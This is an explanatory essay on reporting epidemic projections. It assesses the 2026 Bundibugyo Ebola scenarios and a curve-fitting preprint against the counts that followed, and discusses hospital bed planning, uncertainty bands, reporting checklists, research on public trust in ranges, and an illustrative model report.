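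ECDC also reported estimates from Epiforecasts, a group that includes modellers from the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine. The group's *Estimating the current size of the 2026 DRC Bundibugyo virus outbreak* (Abbott, Sherratt and colleagues, 2026) combined several kinds of data on cases and deaths in Congo with cases exported to Uganda. Its 90 per cent interval for $R_0$ ran from 1.29 to 3.06, which includes both the CDC's central value and the older estimate, so the evidence in June could not settle which was more accurate. ECDC concluded that many different courses of the epidemic were compatible with the data, and that the differences between projections mainly reflected uncertainty about the outbreak rather than the quality of the models.

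### What the counts can tell

When the CDC published its scenarios, the outbreak was still fairly small by official counts. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus, Democratic Republic of the Congo* (2026) reported 515 confirmed cases in Congo as of 6 June. By 22 August, the scenarios' end date, Congo had recorded 5,514 confirmed cases and 2,642 deaths, according to *Day-100 update Bundibugyo virus disease outbreak* (2026) from ESCMID, a European society of infectious disease specialists. Four days later, WHO counted 5,794 cases.

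At first sight this is close to the optimistic scenarios and far below the 20,000 in the headlines. But the model counted all cases, whether or not a laboratory had confirmed them. The table shows how the comparison changes with the number of true cases for each confirmed one, using the CDC's results for 50 deaths by 24 May:

| True cases per confirmed case | Outbreak size on 22 August | Chance with 20% isolated | Chance with 70% isolated |
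|---|---|---|---|
| Less than 1.8 | Under 10,000 | 15% | 94% |
| 1.8 to 3.6 | 10,000 to 19,999 | 20% | 5% |
| More than 3.6 | 20,000 or more | 65% | 1% |

If clinics found most cases, the outcome matched the model's projection for 70 per cent isolation and was unlikely under 20 per cent. If they found fewer than about one case in four, it matched the projection for 20 per cent isolation and was unlikely under 70 per cent.

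Estimates of under-ascertainment cover this whole range. An Imperial College London estimate listed by ECDC put the true number of infections in mid-May at 1.2 to 2.4 times the reported cases. Abbott and colleagues estimated 3.0 to 10.2 times for 13 June. Testing had expanded by August, so neither ratio necessarily applied then. Even if the June ratio had halved, the true number of infections on 22 August would have been about 8,300 to 28,000, and all three rows of the table would still be possible. Some estimates also use cases exported to Uganda to infer the number in Congo. *Cross-border travel patterns affect magnitude estimates for the Ebola Bundibugyo epidemic* shows that these estimates depend on assumptions about travel.

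Deaths are another way to check the projections, because they are often harder to miss than mild cases. In the optimistic scenario, with 50 deaths in May and 70 per cent isolation, 90 per cent of the simulated outbreaks had fewer than 2,000 deaths by 22 August. Confirmed deaths alone had passed that number. The scenario therefore looks less accurate on deaths than on cases, but the comparison depends on how deadly the disease is. The CDC assumed that about a third of infected people die, as in the two earlier Bundibugyo outbreaks, whereas 48 per cent of confirmed cases had died by August. If the true share was a third, 2,642 deaths imply about 8,000 infections, before adding any missed deaths or patients who were still ill. If it was nearly half, there could have been few missed cases, and the scenario's projection of cases would still look accurate.

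The share of patients in isolation is just as uncertain. At a press briefing on 5 June, Satish Pillai, who led the CDC's Ebola response, said the share appeared to be towards the lower end of the scenarios, but could not give a percentage. By August, ESCMID reported that many cases had arisen outside known chains of transmission, so health workers had probably not been watching those people when they fell ill. WHO later put weekly follow-up of contacts at 79 to 84 per cent. These figures can't be used as an isolation rate, because they cover only contacts that health workers had identified, some of whom never fall ill.

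The accuracy of the projection therefore depends on how many patients were isolated and how many cases went unreported. If isolation stayed near 20 per cent and most cases were confirmed, the scenario for 20 per cent was probably too pessimistic, though the outcome doesn't refute it, since 15 per cent of simulations produced such a result. If isolation was equally low but many cases went unreported, the outcome may have been typical of that scenario. If isolation improved to around 70 per cent, the model correctly projected a total below 10,000. This last possibility seems less likely given the problems with tracing cases, but the published counts don't rule it out.

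The projections ended on 22 August, so later counts can't be used to score the scenarios, but they do show that growth in confirmed cases slowed. WHO had counted 12,550 confirmed cases by 2 December, or about 69 new ones a day since 26 August. The daily average was about 71 between 7 and 23 September, so confirmed incidence had been roughly level for three months. Transmission may have settled at about one new infection per case. Or laboratories may have been unable to confirm many more cases each day, which would keep the counts level even while the outbreak grew.

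### A running total that outran its projections

A preprint posted on 18 August 2026 made longer projections for the same outbreak, and it did fit curves to the running total. Its data ended on 14 July, with 2,073 confirmed cases, and its projections ran to 14 January 2027:

| Assumption | Cases by 14 January | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Rapid containment (logistic curve) | 2,624 | 2,446–2,980 |
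| Continued slowdown (Gompertz curve) | 3,942 | 3,519–4,668 |
| 47.6 new cases every day | 10,839 | None |

Four days after the preprint appeared, the confirmed count was 5,514, above both intervals for the following January. By 17 November it had passed 11,000 (WHO, 2026), exceeding the highest of the three projections almost two months before their end date. Even the projection that assumed constant incidence was too low, because daily new cases rose after mid-July.

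The modellers calculated the intervals with a bootstrap. They measured the gaps between the fitted curve and the reported totals, reassigned those gaps to dates at random, and refitted the curve 1,000 times. Shuffling the gaps removes the correlation between neighbouring totals, so the refitted curves vary too little and the intervals are too narrow. The choice of curves was also a problem, because logistic and Gompertz curves have to level off and could not describe an outbreak that went on producing 70 confirmed cases a day.

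A Bayesian version with the Gompertz curve gave a 95 per cent prediction interval of 1,948 to 2,839 cases for January, which did not overlap with the other Gompertz interval. The lower end of the Bayesian interval was below the 2,073 cases that laboratories had already confirmed by July.

In the preprint, the modellers tested the curve by refitting it to data from four earlier dates and projecting the count for 14 July. All four projections were too low, by between 5.7 and 27 per cent. They warned that the slowdown projection might understate the outbreak and described all the projections as conditional. But the label "rapid containment" described only the shape of a curve, and the model contained no isolation rate or other condition that anyone could check.

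### From briefing to headline

CDC officials tried to keep the 2026 scenarios from being read as forecasts. At a briefing on 5 June, Jason Asher, who directs the agency's forecasting centre, told reporters, "A scenario is not a forecast. It is a planning tool" (CDC transcript, *Update on Ebola Outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo*, 2026). He then presented the chart for the smallest of the three starting points, 50 deaths, and compared 20 per cent isolation with 70 per cent.

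Other parts of the briefing blurred the distinction between scenarios and forecasts. Asher said that more than 20,000 cases occurred in "2 out of 3 of our scenarios", but he meant two out of three simulations within one scenario. A few minutes later, Pillai placed the current level of isolation near the lower end. A reporter who combined the two statements could reasonably conclude that 20,000 cases was the most likely outcome.

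The resulting headlines mostly kept the condition. AP's *Ebola outbreak in Central Africa could reach 20,000 cases* (2026) added "without strong public health measures", and ABC News' *Ebola outbreak could exceed 20,000 cases in 3 months* (2026) had similar wording. The coverage reported the probabilities less consistently. ABC's opening sentence used the phrase "strong likelihood" for what would happen if nobody took urgent action. NPR's *CDC report* (2026) quoted Asher as saying that with 20 per cent isolation "more than 20,000 cases are projected", but omitted the rest of the sentence, which gave the frequency of that outcome. NPR included the probability for the 70 per cent scenario and also reported epidemiologist Justin Lessler's view that things need not turn out so badly.

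In 2014, headlines more easily dropped the condition that the projection assumed inaction. KFF's *Media Sources Continue To Report On CDC, WHO Estimates Of Ebola's Spread*, a list of that week's coverage, includes a headline in The Hill that cases "could hit 1.4M by January" and one from Reuters that the US "forecasts" more than 500,000. Politico's headline did call the 1.4 million a worst-case scenario. The CDC had given reporters a single large number for inaction, without a probability, so careful headline writers had fewer qualifications to include.

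### What one outbreak can prove

A scenario projection can miss because its assumed conditions didn't occur, so case counts alone can't show whether the model was wrong. The best test is to rerun the original model unchanged with the conditions that did occur. For the 2026 scenarios, this would mean entering the share of patients isolated each week, how quickly they were isolated, and a better estimate of deaths by 24 May. If the model still produced far too many cases, the error would be in its other assumptions, such as the value of $R_0$ or that behaviour wouldn't change. For 2014, the estimates of isolation in Liberia allow a rough version of this test, but they cover only a few weeks. For both outbreaks, investigators would also need to estimate how many cases went unreported, for example from a survey of past infections.

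Even with perfect records, one outbreak can't show whether a 65 per cent probability was right, because neither outcome would be surprising if the true chance were 35 per cent. Estimating such a probability to within 30 percentage points would take about ten independent outbreaks, and there have been only a few large Ebola epidemics.

A single outbreak can disprove a more definite forecast. The CDC's model gave a 100 per cent chance of fewer than 10,000 cases, assuming 50 deaths in May and 95 per cent isolation. A larger outbreak under those conditions would have shown that something in the model was wrong. Similarly, the August count showed that the preprint's intervals were useless as forecasts for January, but it could not show how much of the failure came from the bootstrap rather than the choice of curve.

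Short-term forecasts avoid part of the difficulty because conditions have less time to change. Abbott and colleagues' model produces them alongside its estimates of the outbreak's size. A forecaster who issues one every week can collect dozens of scores in a long epidemic, but a shared error, such as a wrong assumption about reporting, can affect them all. The scores would also be little evidence of how accurate a three-month scenario is, because small errors in growth have much longer to build up.

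## Reporting projections to decision-makers

Officials usually have to turn a projected range into a single number, such as how many beds to open or nurses to hire. The upper limit is an obvious choice, but if it is too low, they will plan for too few beds or nurses.

The earlier example projected 1,000 cases eight weeks ahead, with a correct 95 per cent range ending at 1,600 and a narrow one ending at 1,073. If every case needs a hospital bed and the modeller reports the narrow range, a hospital that opens 1,073 beds will expect a 2.5 per cent chance of running out, when the true chance is about 38 per cent. It will also expect to be about 15 beds short on average if it does run out, when the correct range implies an average shortage of about 210.

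Even a correct upper limit is not always the right number of beds. Suppose that an unused bed costs $c_u$ and a missing one costs $c_m$, including the harm to the patient who needed it. One more bed is worth opening if the chance that a patient needs it, multiplied by $c_m$, is greater than the chance that it stays empty, multiplied by $c_u$. The hospital should therefore keep adding beds until the probability of having enough reaches

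$$\frac{c_m}{c_m + c_u}$$

For the projection of 1,000 cases, this gives:

| Cost of a missing bed, relative to an unused one | Percentile to plan for | Beds, correct range | Beds, narrow range |
|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 25th | 850 | 976 |
| Equal | 50th | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 9 times | 90th | 1,360 | 1,047 |
| 39 times | 97.5th | 1,600 | 1,073 |

If a missing bed and an unused bed do equal harm, only the central projection matters, and the width of the range doesn't affect the plan. The more unequal the harms, the more the plan depends on the ends of the range, where a range that is too narrow is furthest off. In an epidemic, a missing bed usually does far more harm than an unused one, so the upper end matters. The lower end can matter too, for example when staffing the extra beds would mean closing a maternity ward.

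Modellers rarely know these costs, but they can supply the probabilities that officials usually lack. A projection that gives only a central line and one band leaves officials to guess the percentiles in between. Adding the chance that demand will exceed existing capacity makes the projection more useful. If the region has 1,200 beds, the correct range implies a 22 per cent chance of a shortage, while the narrow one implies practically none.

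### What a band drawn date by date hides

Modellers calculate a simulation envelope separately for each date, so it suits questions about a particular date, such as how many patients there may be on 1 August. Hospitals often need to know how many patients there will be on the worst day, whenever that comes, and the envelope can be badly misleading for this purpose.

Juul, Græsbøll and colleagues (2020), in *Fixed-time descriptive statistics underestimate extremes of epidemic curve ensembles*, illustrate the problem with an imaginary island of a million people. The islanders know everything about an approaching virus except when it will arrive, so their simulated epidemics differ only in when they start. Each peaks at more than 4,000 infected people. But on any given date, most of the simulated epidemics either haven't peaked yet or are already declining, and these lower values pull the band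 down. Islanders who rely on the band prepare for a peak of 2,000 to 3,000.

Real projections have the same fault in a milder form. Juul and colleagues examined 500 simulated epidemics from the Danish COVID-19 forecasting effort, which projected daily hospital admissions from May to October 2020. When the simulations assumed Danes would stop distancing, 67 per cent of the peaks were above the 75th percentile for their date, compared with 54 per cent under a moderate assumption and 38 per cent under an optimistic one. A reader who assumed that the percentile also applied to peaks would expect 25 per cent. Some excess is unavoidable because a peak is the highest point of its curve, but an official cannot tell from the chart how large the excess is.

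One remedy is to rank whole epidemic curves instead of single values. In one version, Juul and colleagues draw 50 simulated curves at random, mark the area they span, and give a point to every curve that stays inside that area from start to finish. After 100 rounds, they treat the curves with the most points as the most central and chart the area covered by the top-scoring half. This method gives low scores to curves with an unusual shape, even if their peaks are ordinary, so ranking by peak height makes more sense for planning hospital beds.

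A simpler remedy is to count how many simulations include the event that hospital planners are worried about. In the Danish example, fewer than half of the simulations had a day with 200 or more admissions, and fewer than 1 per cent had 40 consecutive days with at least 400. Officials can compare such figures directly with a hospital's capacity.

The fault doesn't affect the projection of 1,000 cases much. While outbreaks grow without interruption, the curves for fast ones mostly stay above those for slow ones, so the band describes whole epidemics fairly well. The fault becomes serious when the projection includes a peak whose date is uncertain. Even without a peak, a 95 per cent band for each of 13 weeks has less than a 95 per cent chance of containing all 13 counts. If the weeks were independent, the chance would be 51 per cent. Correlation between the weeks raises it, but the chart doesn't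 show by how much.

*Ensemble forecasts of COVID-19 activity to support Australia's pandemic response* describes 152 weekly reports sent to state, territory and national governments. The main charts showed each day's range as a band, which could obscure the size and timing of a peak, so the forecasting team tried separate charts of both. The team also drew a few randomly chosen simulations over the band, which helped to keep readers from mistaking its edges for the paths of possible epidemics. This took almost no extra work because the simulations already existed.

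An uncertainty band from a single model doesn't account for the possibility that the model is wrong, and better charts can't change that. A report can show a second model's projection beside the first, or at least state that the range assumes the first model is correct.

### What the modellers should disclose

*Mapping the Landscape of COVID-19 Crisis Visualizations* (2021) found that 48 of 57 charts of forecasts showed some uncertainty. Of these, 29 used prediction intervals, 14 compared models or scenarios, and 5 described the uncertainty in words. But a shaded band looks much the same whether the modeller has included every important source of uncertainty or only one.

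King and colleagues end their paper on Ebola with four recommendations. They wrote them for modellers, but an official can turn each one into a question:

1. Fit models to new cases in each period whenever possible, and never to running totals. An official who learns that a projection used running totals knows that its range is probably too narrow, even if the curve passes through every point.
2. If the analysis has to break an assumption, such as the independence of errors, check carefully what that does to the results. The check could be a set of simulated outbreaks, from which the modeller can report how often the intervals contained the true value.
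3. Avoid forecasts from deterministic models, since these cannot represent uncertainty accurately. The answer tells the official whether the band has any allowance for chance in transmission.
4. Prefer stochastic models in most circumstances, and compare outbreaks simulated from the fitted model with the real one. If the simulations look different from the data, the official has a warning about the model before any forecast has failed.

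The first recommendation has the strongest evidence, including the Sierra Leone fits. The third is too broad for judging a particular projection, since the Michigan projection had a wide band even though its model was deterministic. A stochastic model does not guarantee a wide band, so the official should also ask whether the model lets transmission change for everyone at once.

A broader list comes from Pollett, Johansson and colleagues (2021), in *Recommended reporting items for epidemic forecasting and prediction research*. Their checklist, EPIFORGE 2020, has 19 items. A steering committee drafted 20, and a panel of 46 modellers and users of models scored them from 1 to 10 in three rounds by email. Items with an average of at least 8 went into the list, those below 5 dropped out, and the panel discussed the rest at a meeting in January 2020. The table groups the final items by subject:

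| Items | What the modellers report | What an official can find out |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | Whether the study is a forecast, its purpose and its exact target | Whether the number is a forecast or a "what if", and whether it means weekly or total cases |
| 3, 8 | Methods, type of model and assumptions | Whether transmission can change, and which interventions the model assumes |
| 4, 16 | Whether the forecast was made in real time, with a dated version | Whether the modellers could already have known the outcome |
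| 5, 6, 7 | Origin of the data, the data themselves and any processing | Whether the counts are weekly or cumulative, and whether someone scaled up the latest ones |
| 9 | The code, or a reason for withholding it | Whether another team can rerun the model under the conditions that actually occurred |
| 10, 11, 12 | Validation, measure of accuracy and comparison with a simple benchmark | Whether the model has done better than assuming no change |
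| 13 | The forecast horizon and the reason for it | Whether the model has a record that far ahead |
| 14, 15 | Uncertainty, with a summary in plain language | What the range means and what it includes |
| 17 | Weaknesses of the data and methods | What could make the projection wrong |
| 18, 19 | Implications for action and use in other places | Whether the result applies to the decision at hand |

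The item on processing would have alerted readers of the first diphtheria forecast in Bangladesh to its scaled-up recent counts.

Pollett and colleagues say that the EPIFORGE checklist is a reporting standard and not guidance on how to forecast. A modeller could therefore satisfy all 19 items while fitting a deterministic curve to running totals. The checklist also doesn't include coverage by name, so a modeller could report accuracy using only the average error, which gives no information about the range. EPIFORGE and the recommendations of King and colleagues work best together, because officials can use the recommendations to judge what modellers report under the checklist.

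### Does a range cost trust?

Many communicators leave ranges out because they fear admitting uncertainty will make people trust them less. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth on the BBC News website with 1,531.

In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment, tigers or global temperature. One group read, for example, that the United Kingdom had an estimated 1,484,000 unemployed people. A second group also saw a range from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, and a third group saw no range but read that the number could be somewhat higher or lower. Across the four online experiments, the numerical range reduced trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, a small effect, and hardly changed trust in the source.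 The verbal statement reduced trust in the number by 0.55 standard deviations and trust in the source by 0.21. On the BBC website, a range around the unemployment rate did not significantly affect trust in the number or the source.

The wording of a range also affects how much readers trust it. The third experiment used an official estimate that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range from 17,000 to 215,000. People who saw the estimate and both limits trusted the number about as much as people who saw the estimate alone. Trust was lower when the text gave the uncertainty as "±99,000" or left out the central estimate. Putting "an estimated" before the number didn't reduce trust, but readers didn't notice that the number was uncertain.

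These results are reassuring about giving a range, but people may not take in how wide it is. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the range for unemployment, readers had nothing to compare it with, and their impression of the uncertainty hardly changed. A projection should therefore come with an explanation of what the two ends would mean in practice, for example that the existing wards could cope at the lower end but not at the upper.

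Unemployment figures describe the present or the recent past, and people may react differently to uncertainty about the future. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023) report a survey experiment on 10,519 people. Adding a range to current COVID-19 statistics lowered trust in the numbers slightly or not at all, and did not affect trust in the source. In the most relevant experiment, Daoust and Bastien (2021) drew confidence intervals around projected COVID-19 deaths and found no effect on trust in the statistics or on support for preventive measures.

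Averages can hide people who react strongly. According to *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, earlier studies found that between 25 and 49 per cent of participants saw ranges as a sign of honesty and competence, but between 8 and 20 per cent saw them as a sign of dishonesty and incompetence. Whether the reaction depends on what people already believe is also unsettled. Van der Bles and colleagues found that attitudes to immigration did not change how people responded to a range around migration figures. The title of a 2025 paper by Dries, McDowell and colleagues, *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, indicates that prior beliefs do matter. They expected stating uncertainty to reduce trust most among people whose beliefs the evidence supports.

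### How people read forecast charts

Running totals can mislead chart readers as well as modellers who fit models to those totals. In *Impact of COVID-19 forecast visualizations on pandemic risk perceptions*, Padilla, Hosseinpour and colleagues (2022) ran two experiments with 2,549 people in total. Each person rated the risk to themselves and others on seven-point scales, before and after looking at one of 34 types of chart of COVID-19 deaths.

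In October 2020, when weekly deaths in California were falling, Californians who saw a chart of total deaths to date gave higher risk ratings afterwards, while those who saw a chart of weekly deaths gave about the same ratings as before. By December weekly deaths were rising steeply, and the weekly chart raised the ratings too. The effects were smaller in New York, where both lines were flatter. People apparently reacted to the slope of the line, and a line showing total deaths can't slope downwards even when an epidemic is ending.

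The way a chart displayed uncertainty also affected people's ratings. In the December experiment, a chart with six separate forecasts raised the average rating by about 0.4 points, compared with about 0.2 for the other designs. In October, a band showing the middle 50 per cent had the least effect, and people who saw it with weekly deaths lowered their ratings. These results don't show which chart is best, because the questions had no correct answers. Padilla and colleagues advise communicators to choose a design that suits the public response they want. That advice is awkward for an agency that wants readers to trust its charts. A safer aim is to help readers estimate the chance of each outcome correctly.

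*Multiple Forecast Visualizations (MFVs)* (Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues, 2022) measured trust as well as understanding in three studies with 1,299 people. In the first, 200 Americans rated their trust in forecasts of COVID-19 deaths from 0 to 100 and predicted whether deaths would rise or fall over the next two weeks. Participants most trusted a band labelled as a 95 per cent confidence interval, rating it about 10 points higher than a single line and 18 to 36 points higher than charts with 2 to 15 separate forecasts. Among the charts with several forecasts, trust rose with the number of lines up to somewhere between six and nine, then levelled off.

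Yet people who saw the band or the single line were among the least likely to expect a fall in deaths, and deaths fell by 32 per cent. This evidence is limited because everyone judged the same two weeks. If deaths had risen, the ranking of the charts might have been reversed. Adding a worst-case forecast, which people at a government agency had called vital for planning, also made participants less likely to expect the fall.

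In the third study, researchers showed 800 people the same band but told some that it was a 99 per cent interval and others that it was a 95, 50 or 25 per cent interval. Trust stayed high even at 25 per cent, so a correct label is unlikely to protect readers from a band that is too narrow. Adding a sentence such as "in about one week in twenty, cases should fall outside this range" helps, but the best safeguard is a band that contains the stated percentage of outcomes.

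In newer work, *Striking a Balance* compares five displays, ranging from one that shows every individual forecast to one that shows a single statistical summary, in experiments with 695 and 389 people. One of the three intermediate designs, which partly combines the forecasts, produced a significant improvement. *Examining Interpretation Strategies for Multiple Forecast Visualizations with Two and Four Forecasts* studies how people combine competing forecasts, each with its own uncertainty. Officials face this problem whenever two modelling groups disagree, and researchers still know little about how people deal with it.

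Almost all these participants were members of the public who were not responsible for budgets or hospital beds. There is much less evidence on officials. The Australian team improved its charts by talking to the people who received them, but it lacked the capacity to formally test how those people interpreted any of its 152 reports.

### When the outcome is worse than the projection

Any benefit from leaving out a projection's range may not last. *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science* (Kreps and Kriner, 2020) reports five survey experiments with more than 6,000 Americans. Emphasizing the uncertainty of COVID-19 projections reduced trust in science in some contexts. Downplaying the uncertainty could raise support at first, but a later reversal of the projections could cancel the gain or even reduce trust. Kreps told PsyPost that scientists should acknowledge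 that models are simplifications and represent a best estimate.

*Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic* reports an experiment in which one group read a confident announcement about a COVID-19 vaccine and another read one that admitted uncertainty. The two groups initially trusted the government representative equally. Both lost trust after reading conflicting information, but trust ended up 0.34 standard deviations lower in the group that had read the confident announcement.

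In *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns gave 2,165 people in the United Kingdom an estimate of a hypothetical vaccine's safety or effectiveness, either alone or with a confidence interval. The interval did not make people less willing to have the vaccine. Participants then read an update in which the result was at the bad end of the interval. After the update, those who had seen an interval for effectiveness were more willing to have the vaccine than those who had seen only the estimate. The difference for safety was in the same direction but not quite significant. The intervals did little to protect people's opinion of the vaccine itself, so their benefit was limited.

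The interval in that experiment gave protection only because it was wide enough to include the bad result. If 1,400 cases occur, a range up to 1,600 will have prepared people for them, unlike a range up to 1,073. An interval that is too narrow could do more damage than no interval, because the modeller appears to have considered the uncertainty and ruled the outcome out.

### Do wide ranges excuse inaction?

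Some experts worry that reporting the full uncertainty in a projection gives governments a reason to wait. Ben Bolker, a mathematician and biologist at McMaster University, raised this point in Paula Park's SciDev.Net report (2015) when King and colleagues published their Ebola paper. He said that if modellers had expressed great uncertainty in 2014, policymakers might have concluded that too little was known to make acting worthwhile. He still favoured forecasts with reliable statements of uncertainty. King replied, in effect, that attention to uncertainty helps people prepare for a range of likely scenarios.

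The response to Ebola in 2014 gives this worry some support. The CDC's projection of 1.4 million cases encouraged more aid, and it did not include a range for the growth rate. King himself told the University of Michigan that the early warnings had rightly alerted the world. But nobody can know how governments would have responded to a range of, say, 50,000 to 2 million cases, since the upper end would have been just as frightening.

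Uncertainty is usually a poor reason to do less, as the hospital calculation shows. When being one bed short is much worse than having one bed unused, a wider range of projections is a reason to open more beds.

Waiting can be reasonable when a measure is expensive and hard to reverse, and when a few more weeks of data would make the decision much clearer. But the outbreak can grow substantially during the delay. If cases double every five weeks, they grow by about half in three weeks.

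Experiments disagree on whether people act on this logic. Stedtnitz and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Morton and colleagues, in which people were less willing to take environmental action when the probability of extreme weather was given as a range instead of a single number. They also cite Joslyn and LeClerc (2012), who found that openness about the uncertainty of weather forecasts led people to take appropriate precautions and discouraged unnecessary ones. In *Uncertain About Uncertainty*, participants used a forecast to decide whether to issue blankets. They made more cautious decisions when forecasters said they were less confident, and took more risk than was optimal when forecasters didn't state their confidence.

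That last result suggests that a team can express doubt about the model itself by putting a short statement of its confidence beside the numerical range. The statement shouldn't replace the range, since vague wording reduces trust more than numbers do.

False precision can also misdirect resources within a response. If two districts face the same outbreak but one reports a falsely narrow range and the other reports an honest, wider one, the first looks like the safer place to send a fixed number of beds. When a precise forecast fails, officials have less reason to trust the next one. On balance, reporting honest ranges is better, provided that the report connects them to a decision. An official who reads only "between 625 and 1,600 cases" may wait for better numbers. One who also reads that there is a 22 per cent chance of running out of beds, and that opening more takes six weeks, can decide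 whether to start opening them now.

### A half-page report

The example below uses the invented outbreak from the opening section, with 98 reported cases in eight weeks. The numbers are rough estimates of what a stochastic model would give, and the team's record is also invented. The example states the main condition in the same sentence as the central number, so that a journalist who quotes the sentence includes both. Journalists did not always include both after the CDC's Ebola briefing in June 2026.

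> Projection of weekly reported cases, issued at the end of week 8
>
> If transmission continues at about its present rate, clinics will report around 110 new cases in week 12, up from 30 in week 8. There is an even chance of between 70 and 170 cases, and a 95 per cent chance of between 30 and 410. The region's hospitals can admit at most 200 cases in a week, and the chance of more cases than that is about 18 per cent.

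| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Data fitted | New cases in each of weeks 1 to 8, not running totals. Late reports may still raise the count for week 8. |
| Model | Stochastic SEIR model with superspreading. Transmission can drift by about 10 per cent from one generation of cases to the next. |
| Uncertainty included | The growth rate, irregular reporting, chance in who infects whom, and gradual changes in transmission. |
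| Uncertainty left out | Sudden changes in behaviour, and the possibility that the model is wrong. A model in which growth gradually slows fits the same reports about as well and gives around 75 cases in week 12. |
| Past coverage | In two earlier outbreaks, the team's 95 per cent ranges for four weeks ahead contained 22 of 24 outcomes. Both misses were forecasts that were too low, made while cases were rising fast. |
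| Conditions assumed | No new control measures, and no change in the share of cases that clinics report. |
| Next revision | At the end of week 9, or within two days of any change in testing or isolation. |
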